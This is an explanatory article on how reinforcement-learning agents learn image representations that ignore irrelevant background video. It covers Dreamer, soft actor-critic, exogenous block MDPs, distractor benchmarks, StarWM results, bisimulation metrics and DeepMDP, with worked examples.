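# Reinforcement learning representations that ignore irrelevant visual dynamics

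## Learning to act from images that are mostly irrelevant

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. An agent that uses a camera has to turn each image into a compact representation before choosing an action, but most of the image may be irrelevant to the reward. For example, a self-driving car does not need information about the shapes of clouds. Researchers have developed methods for learning representations that leave out such content. They test these methods mostly on simulated robots that move in front of unrelated video.

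### The cheetah and its score

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated control tasks that many of these studies use. In one of them, Cheetah Run, the agent controls a flat, two-legged cheetah. Eighteen numbers describe the cheetah's position and motion, and the agent sets six control signals at every time step. The reward at each step depends only on forward speed v, in metres per second, and is given by r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1)). It rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 10 metres per second, and stays at 1 for higher speeds. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent's return, which is the sum of its rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000.

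The formal name for such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that could help predict what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states. In training, the agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

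A traffic video playing behind the cheetah is a distractor. It changes what the agent observes, but the agent can ignore it without losing any return. The current video frame is technically part of the state, because the next image depends on it, but the rewards never depend on it. The agent gets no labels showing which pixels belong to the cheetah and which belong to the video.

The reward formula includes only speed, so it is a poor guide to what the agent can safely ignore. The angle of a knee is not in the formula, but it affects the cheetah's speed a few steps later. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister et al., 2020) therefore counts a part of the state as relevant if it influences the present reward or influences something that affects reward later. By that standard, the cheetah's whole body is relevant and the traffic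 is not.

### What shapes the latent state

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. The encoder is the neural network that turns it into a much shorter list, the latent state, and the policy acts on the latent state alone. Whatever the encoder leaves out, the policy cannot react to. (One frame shows the cheetah's posture but not its speed, so the encoder needs either several consecutive frames or a memory of earlier ones.)

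The contents of the latent state are learned rather than specified by hand. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce some measure of error, and the choice of measure determines which features the encoder keeps. Three kinds of training signal recur in this literature.

Reward is one signal for training the encoder. A small network learns to predict either the reward or the value from the latent state, and the encoder changes to make that prediction easier. Value is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from the current step on. This signal does not directly train the encoder to represent traffic. However, it provides only a single number per step, and a latent state can be good enough to predict immediate reward yet lack information the agent needs to act. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated humanoid. The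 motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict a reward for moving forward, but choosing the next action may require the pose of the whole body. Predicting value captures more of the relevant information, but the agent has to learn value from its own earlier estimates, which makes the training signal unstable.

Self-prediction is a richer objective that trains the encoder so that the next latent state can be predicted from the current latent state and action. Alone, this objective has a trivial solution, because an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image makes the next state perfectly predictable. Designers therefore combine it with other terms or add safeguards against this collapse. It also favours predictable features whether or not they are useful, such as cars drifting smoothly across the background.

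Reconstruction requires the latent state to keep the most information. A second network, the decoder, redraws the image from that state, and the loss grows with the error at every pixel.

### Two agents

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a widely used model-free agent, which is to say that it learns to act without learning to simulate its surroundings. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, train two kinds of network on a store of past experience. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the long-run payoff of taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy. The payoff includes a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping the choice of action random, which encourages exploration. For each stored step the critic moves its estimate towards

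r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ],

where s′ is the next state, a′ an action that the policy π would take there, and Q̄ a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. To use SAC on images, one puts an encoder in front of both networks. Zhang, McAllister and their co-authors let the critic's error flow back into the encoder, so that the value signal helps to train it.

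Dreamer is a model-based agent that learns a world model and trains inside it. In the original version, described in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), a representation model computes the latent state from the previous latent state, the last action and the new image. A transition model predicts the same latent state without the image, and a reward model predicts the reward from the latent state. Once these models work reasonably well, the agent can start from any stored experience and roll the transition model forward, 15 steps in the standard setting, to estimate the reward from a course of action. It trains its policy and value networks on these imagined sequences, then acts in the real environment to collect more data.

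Dreamer's world model uses all three training signals at once. At each step it maximises the sum of

- the log-probability of the image given the latent state (reconstruction),
- the log-probability of the reward given the latent state, and
- −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the latent state computed with the image and the transition model's guess without it.

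The last term makes latent states predictable and penalizes any information that the transition model could not predict. Dreamer uses the decoder only for training and does not generate images while it acts or imagines.

Hafner and colleagues had good reason to include the decoder. They compared versions of Dreamer on the ordinary Control Suite tasks, which have plain backgrounds, and pixel reconstruction did best on most of them. A contrastive version, which learns to tell the latent state's own image from other images, solved about half. Reward prediction alone was not enough, although they expected that it could be in principle, given a large and varied enough set of experience. With limited data, learning to reconstruct the image teaches the encoder about bodies and joints long before rewards alone would.

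### Why redrawing the image keeps the traffic

On a plain background, almost everything that changes in the image is the cheetah, but this is no longer true when a video plays behind it. Fu, Yang and their co-authors used greyscale driving clips, which fill 83% of the pixels in the cheetah's image. If the latent state contains nothing about the traffic, the decoder can do no better than predict an average background, which leaves an error over most of the image at every step. An error in a shin affects only a handful of pixels. The reconstruction loss does not depend on reward, so it gives the shin no priority over a passing lorry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a representation that relies on reconstruction cannot discard irrelevant detail, because the detail remains relevant to reconstruction.

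That holds when the encoder and decoder have capacity to spare. When capacity is limited, reconstruction favours large things over small ones and can lose the robot. *MuDreamer* (2024) includes images reconstructed by DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, that keep the details of a natural video but omit the robot's body.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, examined more directly what a latent state keeps. They used a toy world in which a coloured shape appears on random video frames. The agent's actions change the shape, its size and its colour, but its position jumps at random at every step, so knowing it doesn't help predict anything. They trained a small network, called a probe, to read these properties from DreamerV3's latent state. The probe recovered the position, which is easy to see but useless, with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with about 0.071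 for a constant guess. It identified the shape, one of four that the agent could control, only 69% of the time. After 15 steps of imagination, this fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Rewards in this world were random noise, so the experiment isolates what reconstruction and prediction preserve without guidance from reward.

### Dreamer at half, normal and double size

Fu, Yang and their co-authors open their paper with an experiment on this competition. They trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run with world models of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the normal number of parameters, changing the width of every layer but not the depth. They trained each size once with the plain background and once with a video background.

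Model size barely affected performance on the plain background, but with video backgrounds performance was much worse at all three sizes and rose steadily as the model grew. Elsewhere in the paper, Dreamer averages a return of 876 on the plain version and 326 with driving videos. The cheetah and its reward are identical in the two versions, and the smallest model could evidently handle them. Fu and colleagues infer that the background uses up capacity that the task needs.

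This is good evidence that the video competes with the cheetah for something that a wider network has more of. But widening every layer enlarges several parts of the model at once, so the results don't show which part is the bottleneck. The experiments also measure return rather than latent states, so a low return could mean that the encoder lost the cheetah's legs, or that it kept them and the transition model predicted them badly. The larger Dreamer probably had room to represent both the traffic and the cheetah, so its higher return doesn't suggest that it filtered out the traffic.

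Two further results in the same paper complicate the idea of a fixed space that fills up with clutter. Dreamer scored 755 with white noise as the background and 326 with driving videos, although noise has much more unpredictable detail than a road scene. Dreamer also did worse when the researchers cut the pool of videos from 737 to 16, which they tentatively attributed to its memorising the clips. Plausibly, the damage in both cases depends on how much of the background a latent state can usefully describe. No short code helps to reconstruct white noise, so the encoder gains little by encoding it, but it gains a lot by encoding a few familiar clips. The later DreamerV3 results in *StarWM* fit this pattern. The return was 895 on plain Cheetah Run, 213 when the background jumped between random frames of a clip, and 73 when the clip played in order, even though the agent in the last case trained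 for three times as long.

A rival explanation is that the problem lies more in how the losses are weighted than in the network's limited capacity. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, point out that the image loss adds up errors over every pixel and colour channel, while the reward loss concerns one number. In DreamerV2 they found the image loss about a hundred times larger. When they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100 on three robot-arm tasks, such as pulling a lever, the agent learned considerably faster with a network of the same size. Its latent states also predicted the true state of the scene better. Reweighting the losses automatically also helped on a Cheetah Run variant with randomised graphics. Removing the image loss altogether gave poor and erratic results, in line with the earlier finding about reward alone.

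The two explanations are compatible, since a weak reward signal does the most harm where features compete for space. The size experiment did not vary the loss weights, so it cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Either way, the decoder is not the only cause. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaced Dreamer's reconstruction term with a form of self-prediction, in which the latent state must predict a slowly updated encoder's output for a later image. In small experiments on three tasks, with three runs each, this agent performed about as well as Dreamer on plain backgrounds but stayed near random performance on natural video. It failed even with a few coloured balls bouncing behind the robot. Li guesses that the agent could satisfy the prediction target by encoding the motion of the distractors.

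### Removed, or merely unused

Later methods therefore increase the influence of reward on what enters the latent state, for instance through bisimulation, which treats two states as the same if they lead to the same rewards now and later. Many of these methods earn high returns even with video playing in the background. But returns cannot show whether training on reward removes features that never affect reward from the agent's internal state or merely leaves them unused.

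If a simulated cheetah runs well in front of a traffic video, its policy can cope with the traffic, but it might do so by giving no weight to the parts of the latent state that encode cars. It would be a stronger finding if the latent state barely changed when the experimenter swapped one clip for another. Even then, a very small change can be enough for a trained network to identify the clip, if the change is consistent. The latent state has lost the information only if no such network can recover anything about the traffic. In the theory, a representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the task requires, and a sufficient representation is minimal if it keeps nothing else.

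The difference between removing information and leaving it unused matters when an agent's actions change things that its reward ignores. For example, a walking robot may knock over objects on its way, and Zhang and colleagues expect a representation learned for walking to ignore objects. A new objective or a safety monitor that reads only the latent state can take the damage into account only if the encoder has kept information about the objects, even if the robot doesn't use it for walking.

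## What counts as a distractor and how it is tested

The traffic behind the simulated cheetah is easy to classify as a distractor because it never touches the cheetah or affects the reward. Objects that a walking robot knocks over don't affect its reward either, but the robot's actions move them. Researchers have defined irrelevance in ways that treat these two cases differently, and most standard tests contain only distractors like the traffic.

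### Exogenous noise

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an agent walking along a path beside a pond. The agent's camera also picks up ducks, other people, swaying trees and changes in the light, none of which the agent affects or needs to know about. The paper formalizes this situation as an exogenous block MDP.

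In a block MDP, the environment has a hidden state z that the agent never sees directly. (Papers often call z the latent state, but it is a fact about the environment and not the output of an encoder.) Each hidden state can produce many different images, but two different hidden states can never produce the same image. This is the block assumption, and it means that every image contains enough information to work out z. An exogenous block MDP further divides z into a task part s and a noise part ξ, which start out independent and change according to

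p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) p(ξ′ | ξ).

The next task state depends only on the current task state and the action, and the next noise state depends only on the current noise state. The ducks don't affect the agent's path, and the agent doesn't affect the ducks. For their experiments in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) use a version in which the reward also depends only on the current task state and the action. Efroni and colleagues left reward out of the equations because they wanted to explore without one, finding policies that reach every task state so that an agent could later learn to maximise any reward.

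A video background fits this model. Luo and colleagues define ξ as the current frame number, so ξₜ = (ξₜ₋₁ + 1) mod N for a clip of N frames. For a still picture, ξ never changes, and for random noise, it takes a new value at every step. In each case, some function takes an image and returns exactly s, with no information about ξ, but training may not find that function.

Noise with its own dynamics makes the function harder to find. Suppose the path has 50 positions and the pond has ten ducks, each in one of five places. The ducks have about 9.8 million arrangements, so a learner that gives every combination of path position and duck arrangement its own state has 488 million states when it needs only 50. Efroni and colleagues show that several earlier algorithms fail in roughly this way. For example, one learns by telling real transitions from fake ones, and the ducks' positions help it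 do so.

Their own algorithm tries action sequences fixed in advance and trains a classifier to predict, from the final image, which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they must have led to the same task state, and the algorithm drops one of them. The ducks carry no information about the sequence, so encoding them doesn't improve the prediction. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows with the number of task states but does not depend directly on the number of noise states. The proof requires the task part to be nearly deterministic but requires no reward, so an agent can learn to ignore purely exogenous content without being told its task.

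### The curtain, the bird, the weather and the aeroplane

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The person controls the curtain, and its position affects how much sunlight gets in. Opening it also scares away a bird resting nearby, but the bird doesn't affect the sunlight. The weather does, but the person can't control it. An aeroplane crossing the sky far away is both outside the person's control and irrelevant to the goal.

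| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | curtain | bird |
| **Uncontrollable** | weather | aeroplane |

Only the aeroplane counts as noise in an exogenous block MDP with the reward condition. The bird reacts to the curtain, so its next state depends on more than its own past. It therefore has to be included in s, even though it doesn't affect the reward. The weather has to be included because it does affect the reward. An encoder that recovered s exactly would therefore keep both the bird and the weather.

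Wang and colleagues treat the bird, the weather and the aeroplane all as noise, because the best plan is to open the curtain whatever those three do. Whether an agent can safely ignore a factor like the weather depends on how that factor enters the reward. Like the bird, the objects that a walking robot knocks over are distractors but not exogenous, since the robot's actions affect them.

### Wind, traffic lights, cameras and obstructions

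Wang and colleagues count something as safe to ignore only if the agent's actions don't affect it and it doesn't affect anything the agent controls. They use the example of wind, which a sailor can't control but which moves the boat. If the wind were part of ξ, the boat's next position would depend on ξ, but in the equation it depends only on s and a, so the wind belongs in the task part.

A traffic light can affect the reward without exerting any force on the car, if the driver is penalized for crossing on red. The penalty depends on both the light and the car's position, so a driver who ignores the light will sometimes choose the wrong action. Yet the light is in the same cell of the table as the weather, which the person at the curtain can ignore. The four cells describe how a variable relates to actions and reward, but that alone doesn't determine whether an agent can discard it.

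A shaking camera is exogenous noise because its motion evolves independently and affects neither the robot nor the reward, so it belongs in the same cell as the aeroplane. But it shifts every pixel in the image, including those that show the robot. An encoder therefore has to represent where the robot's limbs are relative to each other or to the floor, however the camera moves. It can't just ignore a region of the image, as it could with a background video.

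The hardest case is an object that drifts in front of the robot and hides it. The object moves by itself and never touches the robot, so the transition equation still holds, but the block assumption fails because two different poses of the robot can now produce the same image. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, note that distractors can obscure the agent's state in this way, for instance when background movement overlaps with the agent's. The agent then has to rely on memory. It may also benefit from tracking the object, even though the object is exogenous and has no effect on reward, because the object's position determines when the robot will come back into view.

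### The test environments

Most tests start from the DeepMind Control Suite and change what the agent sees but not the physics. A simple version adds coloured balls that bounce behind the robot. A more demanding one plays clips from Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human activities. Many studies convert the clips to greyscale, as Zhang, McAllister and colleagues did in the paper that introduced deep bisimulation for control. Li kept the colours, expecting that to be harder. Luo and colleagues point out that some papers show colour backgrounds in their illustrations but use greyscale ones in their experiments, which makes the difference easy to miss.

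Before these videos are inserted, a test on single pixels is enough to separate the robot from the background. Wang and colleagues replace each pixel whose blue value is higher than its red and green values, which picks out most of the suite's plain backdrop. In Walker Walk, where a two-legged robot has to walk, this rule left parts of the backdrop in place, so they extended it to pixels where blue ties for the highest value. With greyscale video, a similar test also works after insertion, because every background pixel has equal red, green and blue values, unlike the pixels of a coloured robot. For some agents without a decoder, greyscale video is hardly harder than a plain background.

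*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) projects videos behind the robot, changes the colours of all objects in the scene, and moves the camera. Each change can stay fixed for an episode or vary smoothly during it. A difficulty setting β between 0 and 1 controls the colours and the camera. Each colour channel can differ from its usual value by up to β, the camera can swing through angles of up to 90β degrees, and its distance can range from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times normal. The background's difficulty depends mainly on the number of clips, up to 60. The videos play forwards and then backwards to avoid sudden cuts.

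They also measured how much each change hurts an agent trained only on plain images. The best methods lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 or a colour setting of 0.6. Blending in the background video at less than a tenth of full strength had the same effect. Training with video backgrounds helped considerably, but training with colour changes made little difference. All three changes together hurt more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Stone and colleagues define distractions as things that the agent cannot affect, so the bird does not count as one.

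The DMControl Generalization Benchmark has two widely used video settings. In "video_easy", the floor under the robot stays in place and the video plays in the background. In "video_hard", the video replaces everything around the robot, including the floor. Without the floor, the agent loses a fixed texture it could use as a reference for its own movement.

Realistic ManiSkill uses manipulation tasks instead of locomotion. As Freed and colleagues describe it, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of a scanned indoor scene. The environment picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. It therefore tests whether an agent can cope with cluttered, unfamiliar backgrounds, but the distractor has no motion of its own.

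RoboDesk, in the version that Wang and colleagues built, has much more going on. A robot arm sits at a desk facing a large television that plays colour videos. Pressing a green button turns on a small light and gives the television picture a green tint. The agent earns reward for bringing its arm close to the button, for pressing it, and for how green the screen is. The appendix to their paper sorts the contents as follows:

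- The arm, the button, the light on the desk and the green tint are controllable and affect the reward.
- The blocks, the handle and other movable objects on the desk are controllable but do not affect the reward.
- The content of the television programme and the noise in the button's sensor are uncontrollable but affect the reward.
- The flickering room lights and the shaking camera are uncontrollable and do not affect the reward.

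Unlike an irrelevant video, the television programme affects the reward, which includes the strength of green in the picture. A clip of a meadow raises the reward whatever the arm does. This probably explains why an agent that Wang and colleagues trained on the robot's true state instead of images failed to learn the task. It learned only after they replaced the reward for a green screen with a reward for pressing the button. The programme and the green tint also occupy the same pixels, so no mask over the image could separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't.

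Wang and colleagues made a similar change to the Control Suite. In their "noisy sensor" variant, the brightness of a patch of the background video alters the sensor reading from which the environment computes the reward (for the cheetah, its speed). The video looks the same as before, but it now affects the reward, so it belongs in the weather's cell instead of the aeroplane's.

| Test | What varies | Where it belongs | Confined to pixels behind the robot? |
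|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite with balls or video | background | aeroplane | yes |
| The same with a noisy sensor | background and reward | weather | yes |
| The same with a shaking camera | background and viewpoint | aeroplane | no |
| Distracting Control Suite | background, colours, viewpoint | aeroplane | only the background |
| video_easy and video_hard | background | aeroplane | yes |
| Realistic ManiSkill | indoor scene, fixed per episode | aeroplane | yes |
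| RoboDesk | television, objects, lights, viewpoint | bird, weather and aeroplane | no |

A natural-video background thus covers only one of the four cells, usually in the most convenient way, with robot and distractor on different pixels. An agent that copes with such a background has shown that it can ignore something it can't influence and that doesn't influence it. This is weak evidence that it can ignore objects the robot knocks over. Of these tests, only RoboDesk includes distractors of that kind.

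### Playing the video in order or shuffled

Even among distractors in the same category as the aeroplane, the way a distractor moves can change the result. In the *StarWM* study, Zhang and colleagues played the video_hard clips either in order, one frame per simulator step, or shuffled, with a random frame from the same clip at every step. Individual images look much the same in both conditions, but the shuffled background no longer moves smoothly.

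They compared DreamerV3 with several other agents. R2-Dreamer drops the decoder and instead uses an objective that discourages features of the latent state from duplicating one another. StarWM keeps a decoder but limits what it can influence. An attention module looks at an 8-by-8 grid of image regions and selects what enters the world model. A separate stream helps to redraw the rest of the image, and the agent discards that stream when it imagines the future. The reconstruction loss cannot alter the attention module, which learns from two other signals:

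- Inverse dynamics, which means guessing the agent's action from two successive frames, directs attention to whatever the action changed.
- A contrastive loss makes features of successive frames similar to each other and different from those of randomly chosen frames, most of which come from other episodes.

A variant, StarWM-R, also trains the attention module to predict reward. The average returns on three of the tasks were:

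| Agent | Cheetah Run, in order / shuffled | Walker Walk, in order / shuffled | Cartpole Swingup, in order / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 73 / 213 | 327 / 517 | 160 / 144 |
| R2-Dreamer | 427 / 150 | 936 / 158 | 652 / 140 |
| StarWM | 453 / 469 | 905 / 851 | 309 / 563 |
| StarWM-R | 405 / 432 | 857 / 873 | 771 / 651 |

Shuffling the frames lowered R2-Dreamer's return on all six tasks in the main comparison, but it raised DreamerV3's on four of them. The comparison is imperfect because each condition had three runs and the agents trained only a third as much on the shuffled clips. The shorter training may explain part of R2-Dreamer's drop, but not DreamerV3's improvement.

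That improvement probably occurs because an ordered video is predictable. Dreamer penalizes unpredictable information, so encoding the next frame of a smooth clip helps with reconstruction and adds little to the penalty, while encoding a random frame helps just as much but adds more. For R2-Dreamer, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the objective suits smoothly changing backgrounds but offers little protection against others. Temporal coherence therefore changes which training signals the distractor affects, rather than making it harder or easier in general, so a method that does well in one condition can fail in the other.

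The shuffled condition also keeps some structure. Random frames from one clip still resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other clips, so the background can still help to identify the episode. The pattern for DreamerV3 reverses on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. It scored 881 with ordered video and 450 with shuffled frames. But for this task the researchers used different clips and drew each shuffled frame from the whole collection.

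StarWM's attention module removes some background information, at least when frames are shuffled. In a version of the toy world with coloured shapes, the background at each step was one of 20 frames, chosen at random. A probe identified the current frame 82% of the time from DreamerV3's latent state, but only 5% of the time from StarWM's, which is no better than guessing. The module did this without any useful information from rewards.

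The same approach loses useful information when the background is coherent. Zhang and colleagues added a second shape to the toy world that stayed in place throughout an episode, regardless of actions. A probe predicting this shape's position from StarWM's latent state explained 80% of the variance with shuffled backgrounds but only 13% with ordered video. The contrastive loss favours anything that stays consistent within an episode and differs between episodes. Both the shape and a smoothly playing video fit that description, so the latent state can encode the video instead of the shape.

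The target in Reacher poses the same problem in a real task. The arm can't move it, but the reward depends on where it is relative to the arm. StarWM scored 690 on this task with shuffled frames and 391 with ordered video. When the attention module also learned from reward, the score with ordered video rose to 789. The agent can't influence the target or the video, and both are predictable, so neither controllability nor predictability distinguishes them. Reward does, because it depends on the target but not the video.

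## When two observations count as the same state: bisimulation and DeepMDP

Reward distinguishes the target in Reacher from the video behind it, and bisimulation turns this difference into a general rule for deciding which observations an agent can treat as the same state. It sorts states into groups. Two states s and s′ can share a group only if, for every action a,

- R(s, a) = R(s′, a), meaning that the action earns the same reward in both states, and
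- P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a) for every group G, meaning that the action has the same chance of leading to each group.

The second condition compares groups rather than individual states, which makes it possible to ignore a video. Suppose two images show the cheetah in the same pose, one in front of a lorry and the other in front of an empty road. The next images will also differ, because the lorry is still in one of them. But if the grouping ignores traffic throughout, both next images fall into the same group, and the condition holds.

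In the curtain example, bisimulation ignores the aeroplane and the bird but keeps the weather, because the same curtain lets in less light on a cloudy day. For a walking robot, bisimulation ignores objects the robot knocks over, as long as they can't trip the robot later. It can therefore discard more than an encoder that recovers the task part of an exogenous block MDP, because that part includes the bird.

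The idea is much older than learning from images. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, a 2026 paper, traces it to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on when merging states of a Markov chain yields another Markov chain. It is called bisimulation because bisimilar systems can simulate each other. Larsen and Skou introduced a probabilistic version in 1991 for comparing computational processes. In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs with rewards, to shrink MDPs that were too large to solve directly.

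Several groupings can satisfy the two conditions. Putting every state in its own group always works, because it leaves no pairs to compare, but it ignores nothing. An encoder that distinguishes every frame of a traffic video can therefore still satisfy the definition of a bisimulation. Researchers call two states bisimilar when they share a group in the coarsest bisimulation, which has the fewest groups and is the only one that discards everything the conditions allow.

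### A world with four states

In a simple example, a robot stands on the left (L) or the right (R) of a room. A screen behind it alternates between frame 0 and frame 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. The four states are L0, L1, R0 and R1. The robot can stay or move to the other side, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the right.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) describes how Givan, Dean and Greig find the coarsest bisimulation. Their procedure starts with all states in one group. It splits any group whose members differ in reward or in their chances of reaching some group, and it stops when no group needs splitting. In this world, the rewards separate L0 and L1 from R0 and R1. Staying then always leads to the same group and moving always leads to the other, whichever frame is on the screen,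 so the procedure stops with two groups that depend on the robot's position but not on the frame.

Now suppose the floor is slippery whenever the screen shows frame 1, and half of the robot's attempts to move then fail. The robot always reaches the right-hand side when it tries to move from L0, but only half the time from L1. The procedure therefore separates L0 from L1 and, for the same reason, R0 from R1. The frame is now relevant even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

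The running time of this procedure grows with the cube of the number of states. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) designed an algorithm that can work with variables such as position and frame without listing every combination of their values. Both approaches start from a known MDP, but an agent with a camera has to learn the probabilities from experience.

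### Keeping only values or only actions

Bisimulation is one of the strictest forms of state abstraction, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) puts it. "Strict" here means that it preserves a lot about the task and so merges relatively few states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise a ranking of five abstractions that they had published in 2006. From strictest to loosest, these preserve:

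1. the rewards and the transitions between groups (bisimulation),
2. the value of every action under every policy,
3. the value of every action, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards,
4. the best action and its value, or
5. the best action alone.

The world with the slippery floor shows how the looser abstractions differ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of each action, followed by optimal behaviour, are:

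| State | Value of staying | Value of moving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 7.70 | 9.00 | move |
| L1 | 8.10 | 8.55 | move |
| R0 | 10.00 | 8.70 | stay |
| R1 | 10.00 | 9.55 | stay |

No two rows have the same pair of values, so an abstraction that preserves both action values keeps all four states separate, just as bisimulation does. If it has to preserve only the best action and its value, it can merge R0 with R1, because staying is worth 10 in both. If it has to preserve only the best action, it can also merge L0 with L1, so it again ignores the frame.

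Two states can have the same action values without being bisimilar. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now has the same value as one that gives a reward of 1 a step later, if no other rewards follow. An abstraction based on values can merge these states, but bisimulation can't because their immediate rewards differ.

Walsh and colleagues give an example with four variables, which are two grid coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Special actions raise the counter for a fixed penalty, or change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. The abstraction based on action values keeps the colour and both coordinates. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the coordinates, and one that preserves only the best action needs just X. All three ignore the counter, which resembles the bird in the curtain example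 because the agent can change it but its value doesn't affect reward.

An agent that plans in the simplified world produced by the loosest abstraction can arrive at a policy that is not optimal in the real one. The other four abstractions do not carry this risk. Bisimulation has the further advantage that one can check its conditions from rewards and transitions alone, without first finding the optimal policy.

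This ranking also applies to the training signals in modern agents. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that an encoder trained only through a value function, as in a basic model-free agent, only needs to preserve optimal action values. An encoder that predicts rewards and its own next latent state has to meet the stricter conditions of a bisimulation. In theory, then, adding self-prediction to a value signal requires the encoder to keep more, so its benefit for an agent facing distractors has to come from making the relevant features easier to learn, or from some other effect of training.

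### The bisimulation metric

Exact groups are sensitive to tiny differences. If the robot slipped only once in a million attempts, the procedure would still put all four states in separate groups. Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a model are usually estimates, so a small error could separate states that are really equivalent. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form used by Zhang and colleagues, who developed deep bisimulation for control, it is

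d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c W₁(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ].

The first term compares immediate rewards, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The second compares where the action leads from each state. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future, and the discount factor is a natural choice. The maximum selects the action under which the two states differ most.

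W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a shipping problem. Each state has a supply equal to its probability under the first distribution and a demand equal to its probability under the second. The cost of shipping probability from one state to another is the amount shipped multiplied by the distance between the states. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of any plan that meets all the demands. Equivalent states are at distance zero, so shipping between them adds no cost, and it doesn't matter which of them the robot reaches.

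The shipping costs use the same distance d that the formula defines. To calculate d, one can start with a distance of 0 between every pair of states and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

On the dry floor, L0 and L1 have equal rewards, and either action leads to another pair of states that differ only in the frame, so their distance starts at 0 and stays there. L0 and R0 differ in reward by 1, which contributes 0.1 to their distance when c = 0.9, and either action leads to another pair on opposite sides of the room. Their distance is 0.1 after the first round, then 0.19, then 0.271, and it approaches 1. The metric thus gives a distance of 0 between states that differ only in the frame and 1 between states that differ in position.

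On the slippery floor, states on opposite sides are still at distance 1. Let x be the distance between L0 and L1, which by symmetry is also the distance between R0 and R1. Moving from L0 leads to R1 with certainty. Moving from L1 leads to R0 or L0 with equal probability. To turn the first outcome into the second, half of the probability has to travel from R1 to R0, at a cost of x per unit, and the other half from R1 to L0, at a cost of 1. This gives

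x = 0.9 (0.5x + 0.5),

so x is about 0.82. If the robot slipped on only 1% of attempts, the same calculation would give about 0.08. The distance shrinks smoothly to 0 as slips become rarer, whereas the exact grouping changes abruptly at the first possible slip.

Ferns and colleagues also proved that states close together under the metric have similar optimal values. When c equals the discount factor γ, their values differ by at most d/(1 − γ). This bound can be very loose, so states that are far apart can also have similar values. On the slippery floor, L0 and L1 are worth 9 and 8.55, a difference of 0.45, but the bound is 8.2. R0 and R1 have the same value and the same best action, yet their distance is also 0.82, because the metric depends on how easily the robot could walk away from the reward. Deep bisimulation for control avoids some of this by comparing only the actions that the current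 policy would take.

Using the Wasserstein distance matters in practice. On a 5-by-5 grid, Ferns and colleagues compared their metric with a simpler one that adds up differences in the probability of reaching each group, ignoring how similar the groups are. The simpler metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But at high discount factors, as they raised the tolerance for merging states, the simpler metric went abruptly from merging none to merging all.

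### DeepMDP

Computing the exact metric requires solving an optimal transport problem for every action and every pair of states, which is infeasible when each state is an image. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) instead trains an encoder with losses that neural networks can minimise. It still did well in the 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues, which included many later methods.

A DeepMDP consists of an encoder φ, which turns a state s into a latent state φ(s), and two models that work only with latent states. The reward model R̄ predicts the reward for an action, and the transition model P̄ predicts the next latent state. Training minimises two losses:

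L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = W₁(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

The reward loss L_R is the error in the predicted reward. The latent-transition loss L_P is the Wasserstein distance between φP, the distribution of the environment's next state after encoding, and the model's prediction of that distribution. Neither loss requires reconstructing the image.

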